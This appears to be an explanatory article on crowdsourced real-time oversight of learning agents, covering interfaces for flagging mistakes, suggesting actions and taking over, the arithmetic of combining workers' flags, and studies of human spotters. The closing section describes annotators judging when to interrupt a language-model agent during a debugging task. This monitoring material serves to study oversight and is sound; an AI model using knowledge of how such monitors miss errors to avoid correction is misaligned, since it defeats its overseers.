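# Crowdsourced real-time oversight of learning agents: interfaces for flagging mistakes and suggesting actions

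## What it means for many people to supervise a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions and changes its behaviour in response to experience or feedback. In crowdsourced real-time oversight, several people, often strangers working through a web browser, watch such a program while it acts. They press buttons to mark its mistakes, propose better actions or take over the controls. Software merges their button presses into one signal, which is used either to train the agent or to change what it does immediately. The subject draws on reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, and on crowdsourcing, which means giving a job to many people online.

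Suppose an agent is learning to play Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player steers a character through a maze, eating pellets for points and avoiding ghosts. Pac-Man reaches a junction with four exits. A ghost is coming down the left-hand corridor, and the agent turns left. Five workers are watching in their browsers.

### How the agent learns, and why it learns slowly

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) defines the basic terms. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of Pac-Man, the ghosts and the remaining pellets. An *action* is a move available in that state (up, down, left or right). After each action, the game moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that may be positive or negative. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can specify a single action or give every action a probability, such as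 60% for left with the rest shared among the other available moves.

The agent tries to maximise reward over the long run. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines the *return* as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies fifteen steps ahead is worth 0.86 now. The turn at the junction is hard to learn from because its effect on reward comes later. Dying in the arcade game doesn't deduct points; it only stops the agent from earning the points that would have followed. Over many games, the agent has to learn that turning toward a ghost leads to lower scores later, and to separate that turn from the dozens of moves around it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

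At the start of training, the agent's policy is close to arbitrary. Standard training methods also make it try a random move some of the time instead of the one it rates best, since otherwise it would never discover that a move it had rated poorly was good. Early in training, a Pac-Man agent therefore often walks into ghosts. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) lists scores for Ms. Pac-Man, a sequel to Pac-Man, after 100,000 steps of training, or about two hours of human play. Random play earns 235 points and the average human 6,952. The best of the four agents compared averaged just under 2,000, roughly a quarter of the way from random to human. The same agent scored more than ten times the human average at Breakout, so the speed of learning depends a good deal on the game.

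People start a new game with knowledge that an untrained agent lacks. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave 20 participants 100 seconds on each of eight small browser games, with no instructions beyond the controls, and then trained agents on the same games with two standard methods. One method reached the human average on a copy of Flappy Bird after 1 million steps. On another game, the only method to reach it needed 81 million steps, and on two of the eight games neither method did. A person who has never seen a particular maze still knows what an enemy looks like, and a crowd watching the agent can give it that kind of knowledge.

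### Four things a person can tell the agent

| Signal | At the junction | What it tells the agent | What the worker must know | Can it act before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | A worker presses "wrong" after the left turn | Left was a bad choice here | That this move was a mistake | Not by itself, since it follows the action |
| Suggestion | A worker presses "up" | Which exit to take, or to have taken | A good move, ideally the best one | Only if it arrives before the turn and the system acts on it |
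| Intervention | A worker blocks the turn or takes over the joystick | That a person thought it necessary to step in, and what the person did instead | What is about to happen | Yes, if the worker is quick enough |
| Comparison | A worker watches two clips, one going left and one going up, and picks the second | Which clip is better, but not which move made it better | Which behaviour looks better overall | Normally not, since both clips must exist first |

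Suggesting an action gives a learning agent more information than flagging a mistake, but it takes more effort. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes evaluative advice, which judges what the agent did, from informative advice, which tells it what to do. If a junction has four exits and only one is best, correctly flagging a choice as wrong rules out one exit, while correctly suggesting "up" rules out three. But almost anybody can see that walking into a ghost is a mistake, while choosing among the other exits requires some idea of where the rest of the ghosts are heading. *CueLearner* (2025) describes a compromise called relative feedback, in which the trainer picks from a few options to indicate how the action should change, without needing to know the best action.

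Flags are hard to interpret, even though they look like the simplest of the four signals. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main theoretical lesson of work on human feedback is that a flag should be read as information about the policy, namely that some other move would have been better, and not as a negative reward. Methods based on this reading, called policy shaping, use flags to change the agent's action probabilities directly. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) apply policy shaping to several trainers at once in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate each trainer's consistency, C, which is the probability that the trainer's flag is correct.

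People also judge an agent against what they have come to expect of it, so they may approve of a clumsy escape in the first minute but flag a similar one in the tenth. Ji and Chen (2025) looked for this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using live ratings that 50 people gave to agents in three games. The same person often gave very different scores to similar stretches of behaviour, though this was less clear in the simplest game. A shifting standard could explain the differences, but so could carelessness, and the plots they show cannot separate the two.

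A worker may also press nothing. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, which bases its classification on 141 papers, that silence can count as agreement. At the junction, it may equally mean that the worker was looking at something else. An interface with only a "wrong" button cannot distinguish approval from inattention, which is one argument for adding a "right" button.

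Of the four, only an intervention changes the outcome by definition, but it is less clear what the agent should learn from it. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks and recorded when they took over. Single bad actions did not predict the takeovers well. People stepped in after progress had stalled or gone backwards for a while, and their corrections were often worse than the actions of a well-trained reference policy. An algorithm that treats the last action before a takeover as the mistake will therefore often pick the wrong action, and one that copies the corrections will learn mediocre behavior. The timing of takeovers could be quite different in Pac-Man, because a supervisor has time to notice that a robot arm has stalled but must react quickly to a ghost two squares away.

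Intervention is limited by how fast people react, and one remedy is to show them what the agent is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) describes a system that overlays a robot's planned motion on the operator's view of the workspace, so that the operator can take over before the error happens. In the maze, the interface would draw an arrow to the left while Pac-Man is still approaching the junction. The system also saves the plan that the robot never carried out and pairs it with what the person did instead, which produces a comparison without extra work for the operator. Ji and Chen also extract comparisons from live ratings, by pairing moments from the same five seconds. Neither method needs people to look at two recordings, which is how comparisons are usually collected.

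### From the screen to the crowd and back

*Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) describes Legion, a system with most of the components needed for a crowd to supervise a learning agent. Legion itself had no learning agent. Its workers drove a small wheeled robot toward a kettle or typed figures into a spreadsheet. If a Pac-Man agent replaced the robot, the loop would run as follows.

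A program on the agent's computer captures the game's part of the screen and streams it as video to the workers' browsers. If the connection slows down, Legion drops frames instead of queuing them, so that workers see the most recent picture available. Suppose Pac-Man nears a junction and starts to turn left. Three workers press "up", one presses "down", and one presses nothing. Each worker's page shows the key that worker pressed and whether the game last followed that worker or the rest of the crowd. Legion's designers also tried showing the winning key, but workers copied it to raise their agreement score, on which their bonus depended.

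The server gathers the presses that arrive within a short window, one second in Legion's experiments, and uses an aggregation rule to combine the workers' inputs into one signal. A simple vote here gives "up". The server can send that result to the game as an override, which helps only if Pac-Man has not yet left the junction. It can also send the result to the learning algorithm as an update, which makes "up" more likely the next time the agent meets a similar position. The agent then picks its next action, and the workers respond to the new picture.

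Timing complicates this kind of supervision. If 100,000 steps correspond to two hours of play, the agent makes about fourteen decisions in a one-second feedback window. A press inside the window does not show which decision the worker meant, and a ghost may have caught the agent by the time the window closes. Designers can slow the game down, hold the agent at junctions until the votes are in, or credit each press to a slightly earlier moment to allow for reaction time. Each of these choices affects how useful the crowd's feedback is.

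In post hoc review, people judge recorded behaviour without time pressure and can pause or replay it. In the method of Erskine and colleagues, for example, the program waits until a game of Pac-Man is over, then picks out the moves it was least certain about and asks the trainers whether those were right or wrong. The answers come too late to affect that game, but a reviewer with a replay can see how a move turned out before judging it, and nobody spends effort on moves the agent had already mastered. A live worker has to predict the outcome, so accuracy figures from post hoc review are likely to overstate how accurate a live system would be.

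### Why use several people, and what they cost

Lasecki and colleagues define the crowd as "a dynamic pool of anonymous workers of varying reliability". Workers may be paid or unpaid, and the people running the system can't rely on any particular worker to stay. In the robot-driving trials, between 1 and 14 people voted at least once per run, and about three voted in an average one-second window. The example of five workers at the junction is therefore idealised, since both the number of workers and who they are could change within a minute.

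That instability is a reason to recruit more than one worker. When a single worker drove the robot, only 4 of 10 runs succeeded, because workers who did not finish quickly tended to disconnect. All 10 succeeded when the system handed control to another worker as soon as the first had been inactive for five seconds. One person still drove at a time, so the improvement came from having a replacement ready.

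Guarding against error and inattention requires a different kind of redundancy. If each of five workers judges the left turn correctly four times out of five, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Independence is an optimistic assumption for people who watch the same delayed video and misread the same ghost. It is more plausible when mistakes come from fatigue or inattention, both of which Ji and Chen list among the reasons for combining judgements from many evaluators.

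Legion's workers received 5 cents for each task the crowd completed, plus a bonus of up to 10 cents. Runs took about 100 seconds on average with the best-performing aggregation rule. At those rates, paying five people to watch two hours of Ms. Pac-Man would cost roughly $18 to $53, not counting any payment for waiting. Merging inputs may also drive some workers away. Several complained that the robot was ignoring their instructions, when in fact other workers had outvoted them, and Lasecki and colleagues suspect that people who felt unheard left earlier.

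The larger problem is time. One kind of agent needed 81 million steps of training. Truong and colleagues could train such agents at about 350,000 steps a second, so the whole run would take around four minutes. Showing it to people at sixty steps a second would take more than two weeks without a break. If a crowd watches everything live, the agent can train only as fast as people can watch, and Ji and Chen call continuous human supervision "costly, time-consuming, and ultimately unsustainable". Their solution is a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score behaviour. It replaces people during training, so the agent can keep learning from its scores after the workers have left.

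## The theory of combining flags and suggestions

The simplest way to combine a crowd's judgements is a majority vote, whether the judgements change the agent directly or train a reward model first. If five independent workers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that all five are right (0.8⁵, or 33%), that exactly four are right (5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 41%), and that exactly three are right (10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20%).

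The same calculation gives only 68% for workers who are right 60% of the time. For workers who are right 40% of the time it gives 32%, which is worse than asking one of them. The Condorcet jury theorem of 1785 is the general result for yes-or-no questions: if independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Salisbury (2018), in *Crowd Robotics*, a thesis on guiding drones with online crowds, points out that live control breaks the theorem's conditions, because the agent usually has more than two possible moves and seeing what it does after each vote influences how people vote next.

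### Why a single flag is usually wrong

Suppose that 1% of the agent's actions are mistakes, and that each worker flags 80% of the mistakes but also 5% of the good actions. In 10,000 actions, one worker flags 80 of the 100 mistakes and 495 of the 9,900 good actions. Only 14% of those 575 flags are correct, even though the worker judges about 95% of all actions correctly, because good actions far outnumber mistakes.

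Requiring several flags before raising an alarm removes most false alarms. The results below are for five such workers whose errors are independent.

| Flags required, out of five | Mistakes caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 good actions | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,240 | 4% |
| 2 | 99 | 224 | 31% |
| 3 | 94 | 11 | 89% |
| 4 | 74 | 0.3 | 99.6% |
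| 5 | 33 | under 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed mistakes do. Lowering the threshold from three flags to two catches about five more mistakes but adds about 212 false alarms, or roughly forty for each extra mistake caught. That is too many if every alarm stops the game, but may be acceptable if a missed mistake wrecks an expensive robot.

Redoing this calculation in odds is useful because the more elaborate rules work the same way. Before anyone presses a button, the odds that an action is a mistake are 1 to 99. Each flag multiplies them by 0.8/0.05, or 16. Each worker who watches and does not flag multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or 0.21. One flag on its own gives odds of 16 to 99, the same 14% probability as before. If exactly three of the five workers flag the action, the probability is 65%. The 89% in the table is higher because it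 also covers alarms with four or five flags.

### From flags to action probabilities

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) used this kind of reasoning to train an agent. Its algorithm, Advise, lets a trainer press "right" or "wrong" after an action. It describes the trainer by a single number, the consistency C, which is the probability that a verdict is correct, and treats this probability as the same for good and bad actions. C differs from the 14% above, which is the probability that a flagged action is bad and depends on how rare mistakes are.

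If the action was right, a "right" press has probability C. If it was wrong, the same press has probability 1 − C. So each "right" press multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" press divides them by the same amount. Starting from even odds, the result is

odds that the action is right = (C/(1 − C))ᴰ,

where D is the number of "right" presses minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8 and D = 2, the odds are 4² = 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. Five "right" presses against three "wrong" ones give the same answer as two against none, since only the difference counts.

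Griffith and colleagues assume that each state has exactly one best action. Under that assumption, Advise multiplies the agent's probability for each action by (C/(1 − C))ᴰ, using that action's D, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose that at the junction the agent gives left 60%, up 20%, and down and right 10% each. Two workers with C = 0.8 press "wrong" after a left turn, so D is −2 for left and 0 for the other moves. Advise divides left's 60 by 16 to get 3.75, while the other moves still total 40. After rescaling, left has 9%, up 46%, and down and right 23% each.

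Multiplying also lets the agent's experience outweigh its trainers' feedback. If long practice had taught the agent to give left a 99% probability, the same two flags would lower it only to 86%. This makes up for a weakness in the formula, whose even starting odds are far too pessimistic for a well-trained agent that seldom errs. But when the agent is confidently wrong, it takes four such flags, with none in the other direction, to bring left below 50%.

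Turning flags into rewards requires deciding how many points a flag is worth. Griffith and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 for the reward-based method they compared with Advise, and settled on 100 for Pac-Man and 1 for the road-crossing game Frogger. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, add that reading flags as rewards requires a lot of bookkeeping from the trainer. A move that creates a problem would have to lose more points than all the later moves that limit the damage could gain, or the agent might gain points overall by getting into trouble. Advise requires only C, and the trainer has to judge only whether the last move was a good one.

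### Workers of unequal quality

Griffith and colleagues used a single trainer and gave the algorithm that trainer's C in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise to a group by multiplying one factor per trainer, each with its own C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted vote, in which each trainer's verdict has weight log(C/(1 − C)).

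With natural logarithms, a worker with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 2.20 and a worker at 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. If the worker at 0.9 presses "wrong" and two workers at 0.6 press "right", the sum is −2.20 + 0.81, or about −1.39. The odds are 4 to 1 that the action was wrong, although a simple majority would have approved it. Six workers at 0.6 would be needed to outvote the one at 0.9. A worker at 0.5 is guessing and gets a weight of zero. A worker at 0.3 gets −0.85, so the system treats a "right" from that person as evidence that the action was wrong. In simulations, Yamagata and colleagues found that trainers at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful once the algorithm had learned how reliable each was.

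Suggestions need a different weight. With four exits, a worker choosing at random is right 25% of the time, so the advice of one who is right 30% of the time is still slightly informative and shouldn't be reversed. If a worker's errors fall evenly on the three wrong exits, a suggestion of "up" multiplies the odds of up against any other exit by 3C/(1 − C), which is 12 for a worker with C = 0.8 and 1.3 for a worker with C = 0.3. In the earlier example, three workers pressed "up" and one pressed "down". If C is 0.8 for all four, the odds for up, down, left and right are 1,728 to 12 to 1 to 1, and up is the best exit with a probability of 99%. The assumption of evenly spread errors is optimistic, because people who misjudge where a ghost is heading will tend to pick the same wrong exit.

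### Estimating reliability without known answers

Nobody knows each worker's reliability, C, in advance. Designers can estimate it by testing workers on moves that the designers already know are good or bad, but a live game offers few of these. The alternative is to infer reliability from how often workers agree with one another.

Workers' accuracy can be estimated from how often they agree, without knowing any correct answers. Let C be the probability that a worker is right, and let e = 2C − 1, so that e is 0 for a worker who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Two independent workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 + e₁e₂)/2. Suppose the first and second workers agree on 74% of moves, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The products e₁e₂, e₁e₃ and e₂e₃ are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and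 dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is 0.8 and the first worker's C is 0.9. The same steps give a C of 0.8 for the second worker and 0.6 for the third.

But e₁ = −0.8 also solves the equation. Three workers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with one another exactly as often. We cannot tell a good crowd from a mostly wrong one by agreement alone, so every method needs outside information, usually an assumption that most workers are better than chance.

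The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method, a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), in 1979. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority vote, and scores each worker against them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the workers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. The full model can give each worker separate error rates for good and bad actions, so it can represent a worker who catches 80% of mistakes and falsely flags 5% of good moves. A simpler "one-coin" version uses a single accuracy per worker, as Advise does.

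Yamagata and colleagues adapted EM to a learning agent by using the agent's own policy as the outside information. Suppose a worker has pressed "right" three times and "wrong" once after the same move, and the system assigns a 90% probability to that move being the best. The expected share of correct presses is (0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1)/4, or 0.7, which becomes the new estimate of that worker's C for the move. The system averages these estimates over the states the agent visits.

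The calculation starts with C at 0.5, so its first pass scores workers entirely against what the agent has learned so far, which is very little early in training. An agent that rates four exits equally gives each a 25% chance of being the best, so a worker who always presses "wrong" would start with a score of 75%. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to states with large learned values and a lot of feedback. In a simulation with eight trainers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, all the estimates converged on the true values.

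Erskine and colleagues replace the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, using a technique called variational inference. Their starting assumption, a Beta(90, 10) distribution, treats each worker as if 90 of 100 earlier flags had been correct. The algorithm takes the agent's policy as its initial belief about which moves are best and then repeats three steps:

1. For each worker, it adds up the expected numbers of correct and incorrect flags under its current belief.
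2. It adds these to the initial 90 and 10, which gives a new distribution for that worker's C.
3. It multiplies the agent's policy by the newly weighted flags to get a new belief about the best moves.

When the numbers converge, the agent uses the final belief as its policy. In the simulations, estimating C worked better than assuming a wrong value, but not as well as knowing the true value.

The optimistic starting assumption takes many flags to overcome. One of the four simulated trainers in the maze games had a C of 0.3. Even if the system could tell which of this trainer's flags were correct, its estimate after 100 flags would be (90 + 30)/200, or 0.6. It would need more than 200 flags before it began treating the trainer's flags as meaning the opposite. A worker in a crowd like Legion's might leave long before the estimate became reliable. A weaker starting assumption would let the estimate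 adapt faster, but a few unlucky flags could then give a good worker a low score.

These methods also go back over all the flags several times, which takes longer as flags accumulate. *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings, 2019) avoids this by making one update for each new label. When a worker answers, the algorithm estimates the worker's accuracy from their earlier answers and the current probability that each was correct. It converts the accuracy into a log-odds weight and adds it to the running total for the question. Suppose a worker has given ten answers, of which the system expects 7.5 to be correct, and the starting assumption counts as two correct answers and one incorrect. The estimated accuracy is (7.5 + 2)/(10 + 3), or 0.73, and the worker's next answer has a weight of 1.0.

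The fast version of this algorithm runs about as quickly as a majority vote, but it evaluates early answers with little information about the workers and never returns to them. A slower version processes the answers in several different orders and is more accurate. Keeping a running total also lets a live oversight system act before everyone has answered. If workers with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 both press "wrong", the odds are already 36 to 1, and Pac-Man may lose a life while the system waits for three more people.

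All of these estimates assume that a worker is equally reliable in every situation. But a person may be excellent at noticing a ghost two squares away and poor at judging which route through the maze will earn more reward later. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of states, which would require even more flags from each worker.

### Errors that workers share

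The arithmetic so far assumes that workers make mistakes independently. Suppose a fifth of each worker's false flags come from moments that fool everybody, such as a video frame that makes a safe turn look fatal. Each worker still flags 5% of good actions, but all five raise a false flag on 1% of good actions. That adds 99 false alarms per 10,000 actions, and the share of three-flag alarms that are correct falls from 89% to about 47%. Recruiting more workers would not help, because they would see the same frame.

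One person's repeated flags can be just as misleading. In Advise, five "right" presses from a worker assumed to be correct with probability 0.8 give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the move is right, even if all five concern the same move in the same position. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a teacher who has misjudged a position once may well misjudge it again. Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer knows the right answer and that errors occur only in transmission to the agent, so enough feedback will always reveal the best action. But a worker who misunderstands the game will make the system more confident in the wrong move. Copying has a similar effect, since Legion's workers who imitated the winning key added votes without adding information.

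Shared errors matter most when a system uses the crowd's confidence to decide whether to intervene. If four of five workers press "wrong", the vote share is 80%. For independent workers who are each right 80% of the time, and even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives odds of 64 to 1, or 98%. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared such confidence figures with the true answers in 39 sets of human labels. On average, vote shares understated accuracy and the Dawid–Skene method overstated it. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for the majority vote and 14 for Dawid–Skene.

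Singer and colleagues also prove that the Bayesian vote is perfectly calibrated when workers behave as its model assumes, which includes making independent errors. Shared mistakes could therefore explain the overconfidence, as could badly estimated reliabilities. Rescaling the Dawid–Skene probabilities reduced the gap to about 6 points, but this requires some items with known answers. The labels came from tasks such as describing images and rating the tone of a text, so the size of the error could differ for people watching a game. Still, the overconfidence is a good reason not to let a system override an agent merely because the formula gives a probability of 98%.

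### When more than one move is good

Advise assumes a single best action, but at many junctions two exits are equally safe. Griffith and colleagues made their test games fit this assumption by subtracting 10 points from the reward for every additional optimal action. Designers cannot adjust a crowd's opinions in the same way to leave only one best action.

Cederborg and colleagues showed that assuming there is only one good action can make feedback less useful. They compared 26 human teachers with a simulated one that knew a single winning strategy for Pac-Man. The human feedback was more useful to the agent, because people could approve of several winning strategies, while the simulated teacher marked moves from any other strategy as wrong. The version of Advise that they used evaluates each action separately, without assuming that only one is good. In the junction example, it would lower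 the probability of left from 60% to 15% instead of 9%, because a flag against left no longer counts as evidence for the other three exits.

When a crowd is split between two good suggestions, averaging them can produce a dangerous action. Suppose a robot must steer around an obstacle, and half the crowd says left (−1) while the other half says right (+1). A program that fits one steering value x by minimising squared error minimises (x + 1)² + (x − 1)², which equals 2x² + 2. The minimum is at x = 0, which steers the robot straight into the obstacle. Averaging works when people's answers scatter around one true value, as Salisbury notes of the case in which fairgoers guessed the weight of an ox, but here a bad value lies between two good ones.

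*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes a test of this with a robot that had to push a block past an obstacle. Half of the 100 training demonstrations passed the obstacle on the left and half on the right. A standard imitation method learned to push the block forward into the obstacle, while a method that chose between distinct outcomes went around it. Jia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ODE Policy*, still give averaging as the drawback of policies that use plain regression. Their policy adds a random offset to the direction of movement so that it can commit to one side.

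A vote picks one of the options instead of averaging them. Lasecki and colleagues required discrete inputs in Legion because software can only recognise agreement between inputs it can match. Key presses are already discrete, and Legion made mouse clicks discrete by assigning them to the cells of a grid. The grid is crude because two clicks on the same button can land in different cells and look like disagreement. For clicks on a video, Salisbury recommends clustering, which groups nearby points and can find several targets at once.

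Voting can still fail when successive votes conflict. If the crowd is evenly split and votes again in each one-second window, left may win the first and right the second, so the robot still heads for the obstacle. When each worker chooses a side at random in every window, two successive windows disagree half the time. Lasecki and colleagues suggest that tasks with many such decision points may need rules that keep to one strategy over several windows, for instance by leaving one worker in charge for a while.

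Votes can also split between similar options. If two workers prefer up, two prefer down and one prefers right, a simple vote produces a tie between up and down. In a Borda count, each worker ranks the options and higher ranks earn more points. If the other four workers all rank right second, right would win as the move that most people find acceptable. But pressing one key does not give a full ranking, and a worker may not have time to rank four exits, so Salisbury developed a real-time version of the method.

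### What silence means

Advise ignores a trainer's silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) treats silence as evidence whose meaning depends on the trainer's habits. In its model, a trainer first judges the action, with probability ε of error, and then decides whether to respond. The trainer stays silent with probability μ₊ if the action seemed correct and μ₋ if it seemed incorrect. Silence therefore has probability (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action and εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after an incorrect one.

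A trainer who nearly always praises and seldom criticises might have μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. Silence then follows 18% of correct actions and 82% of incorrect ones, so it divides the odds that the action was right by about 4.6. For a trainer with the opposite habit, silence multiplies the odds by the same amount. If the trainer is equally likely to respond in both cases, silence gives no information about whether the action was right. Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions from two online studies. In 125 sessions people mainly gave praise, in 93 they gave both kinds of feedback, and in only 6 did they mainly criticise. In the remaining 3 they hardly responded. Silence was thus a sign of disapproval far more often than of approval. Their algorithms can learn a trainer's habit during training.

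Cederborg and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. Their 26 teachers were silent 30% of the time on average, and the agent learned best when it treated silence as approval. This held even for teachers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the teachers were commenting on videos of the experimenters playing, and most of the moves were better than random ones. The agent also learned better from a data set that labeled every move in the videos as good than from one that labeled every move as bad. The finding may therefore reflect the quality of the play more than what people mean by silence.

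In a crowd, a silent worker may not be watching. If the praising trainer above looks away half the time, silence follows 59% of correct actions and 91% of incorrect ones, so it divides the odds that an action was correct by only 1.5. Inattention also weakens the evidence from silence in the rare-mistake example, where three workers flagged an action and two did not. If those two were watching and saw nothing wrong, the probability that the action was a mistake is 65%. If they were not watching, their silence carries no information, and the probability is 98%. A key that workers hold down while they watch would let the system distinguish the two cases.

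## Experiments on spotting an agent's mistakes

The calculations above assumed workers who catch 80% of mistakes and flag 5% of good moves. A few studies have looked at whether real people come close to those rates, separately from whether their flags help an agent learn.

### Crowd workers watching Pac-Man

The closest match to the five workers at the junction is *Generating Real-Time Crowd Advice to Improve Reinforcement Learning Agents* (de la Cruz, Peng and colleagues, 2015). Its four authors included Walter Lasecki, who had led the work on Legion. They used Pac-Man as a stand-in for navigation and asked online workers to flag when the agent had made a poor move and suggest the move it should have made. They collected some of this feedback live and some afterward. Workers could flag mistakes and suggest moves accurately, though they also made errors, which the paper discusses.

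De la Cruz and colleagues did not train an agent in this study. They present it as a first step, since a system that learns from live crowd advice needs a crowd that can supply it. They published a second version the same year at a conference on intelligent user interfaces.

The accuracy of workers' suggestions means more in some parts of the maze than in others. In a corridor, Pac-Man can only go forward or back, so a worker who sees that one direction is wrong knows the other is right. At a four-way junction, a worker who knows only that left was wrong and guesses among the other three exits will be right a third of the time. A score of 70% would therefore be poor if most mistakes happened in corridors, but good if most happened at four-way junctions.

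Scoring the flags also requires a list of the true mistakes, and in Pac-Man the fatal move often comes well before the death. Suppose Pac-Man enters a long corridor with one ghost ahead and another closing in behind. Once the second ghost reaches the entrance, Pac-Man can't escape. A worker who presses "wrong" when Pac-Man dies two seconds later has flagged a real mistake, but about 28 decisions late, since the agent makes about fourteen decisions a second. A reviewer with a replay can go back to the entrance, although knowing how the game ended may make a reasonable risk look like a mistake.

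HIPPO Gym, a later platform for this kind of study, offers something between live watching and replay because the speed of the task is adjustable. Taylor, Nissen and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Improving Reinforcement Learning with Human Assistance* as a website connected to a server that runs the agent and its game, so participants need only a browser. They can click to identify the agent's mistakes. Slowing the game gives them more time to notice the second ghost before Pac-Man enters the corridor. It doesn't help someone who recognises the mistake only when Pac-Man dies, because the death still comes 28 decisions after the wrong turn.

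Taylor and colleagues also warn that many studies of human teaching, including some of their own, replace the human with a partly trained agent, and that it is unclear how such stand-ins differ from people. The same doubt applies to simulated trainers with a fixed consistency, so measurements of real workers matter. But those measurements may not carry over from one task to another. In earlier work by Taylor and colleagues, people's gaming experience correlated with how they piloted a drone remotely. Other researchers found that people without a robotics background taught a robot differently from roboticists, which affected how well some algorithms performed. Most people know Pac-Man, so a crowd that does well at it could do much worse on an unfamiliar task.

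### One alert button and a long watch

An untrained Pac-Man agent makes mistakes constantly, so its watchers always have something to do, while people watching public surveillance feeds rarely do. Salisbury reviews projects that streamed live video to volunteers, who looked for illegal border crossings or shoplifting. Volunteers who saw something alerted an expert, such as a border patrol officer or a security guard, who decided whether to act. The projects produced many false alarms and attracted few participants, many of whom soon quit out of boredom.

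Salisbury gives no rates, so it is hard to tell how poor the volunteers' judgement was. When offences are rare, most alerts will be false even if the watchers are careful, just as most flags are false when an agent seldom errs. The arrangement may also have encouraged volunteers to report too much, because they lost nothing by raising a false alarm, while the expert had to check it.

A mountain-rescue trial used the same kind of alert with a better result. People watched live video from a drone and were to press a button when they saw the search target, and many did so when it was on screen. There was only one target, and it was presumably easier to recognise than a shoplifter.

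A cluster of presses like this is easy to tell apart from scattered false alarms. Suppose 100 people watch a feed and each presses by mistake once an hour, at random. That makes 100 false alarms an hour, far too many for one expert to check. But a ten-second window contains only 0.28 of them on average, and five or more would fall in the same window only about once in ten days of continuous watching. If a fifth of the crowd notices a real target, twenty presses arrive together. A rule that alerts the expert only when a window contains at least five presses would therefore almost never do so unnecessarily.

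This rule fails when few people participate, because a feed with three watchers cannot produce five presses. It also fails when many people make the same mistake, since a hiker in the same jacket as the missing person could easily draw twenty presses.

Counting presses also doesn't show which object people saw. Salisbury argues that a single alert button would fail in a search with several targets on screen at once, and wants workers to mark each target's location instead. DBSCAN, a clustering method, can combine their clicks. Its two settings are how close together the clicks must be and how many make a cluster. With a single Pac-Man, the location is obvious and the hard part is finding the right moment. The same method could group flags made close together in time.

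### Three people, 56 actions and no unanimous flag

The right moment to interrupt a software agent is much harder to define than the target of a search for a missing hiker. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, studied this problem using the record of a language-model agent, a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses a command, reads the result and chooses the next one. The agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude, took 56 actions to fix a bug in a software library for astronomers, and struggled for a long time in the middle.

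Three annotators separately reviewed the record using the same written instructions. For each action, they could call for three kinds of intervention. *Pause* meant the agent should stop, for instance because it was about to repeat a failing approach. *Reflect* meant it should step back and consider alternatives. *Clarify* meant it should spell out what was unclear before going on. Under the instructions, interventions were to be the exception.

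The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, which covered 23 different actions in total. Two annotators flagged the same action in six cases, and all three never did. A system that required two flags out of three would have raised six alarms, and one that required all three would have raised none.

Raw agreement is a misleading way to compare annotators when flags are rare. Two people who each flag a tenth of the actions at random will agree on 82% of them, mostly because both leave the same actions alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

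κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of actions on which the two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them flags. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce.

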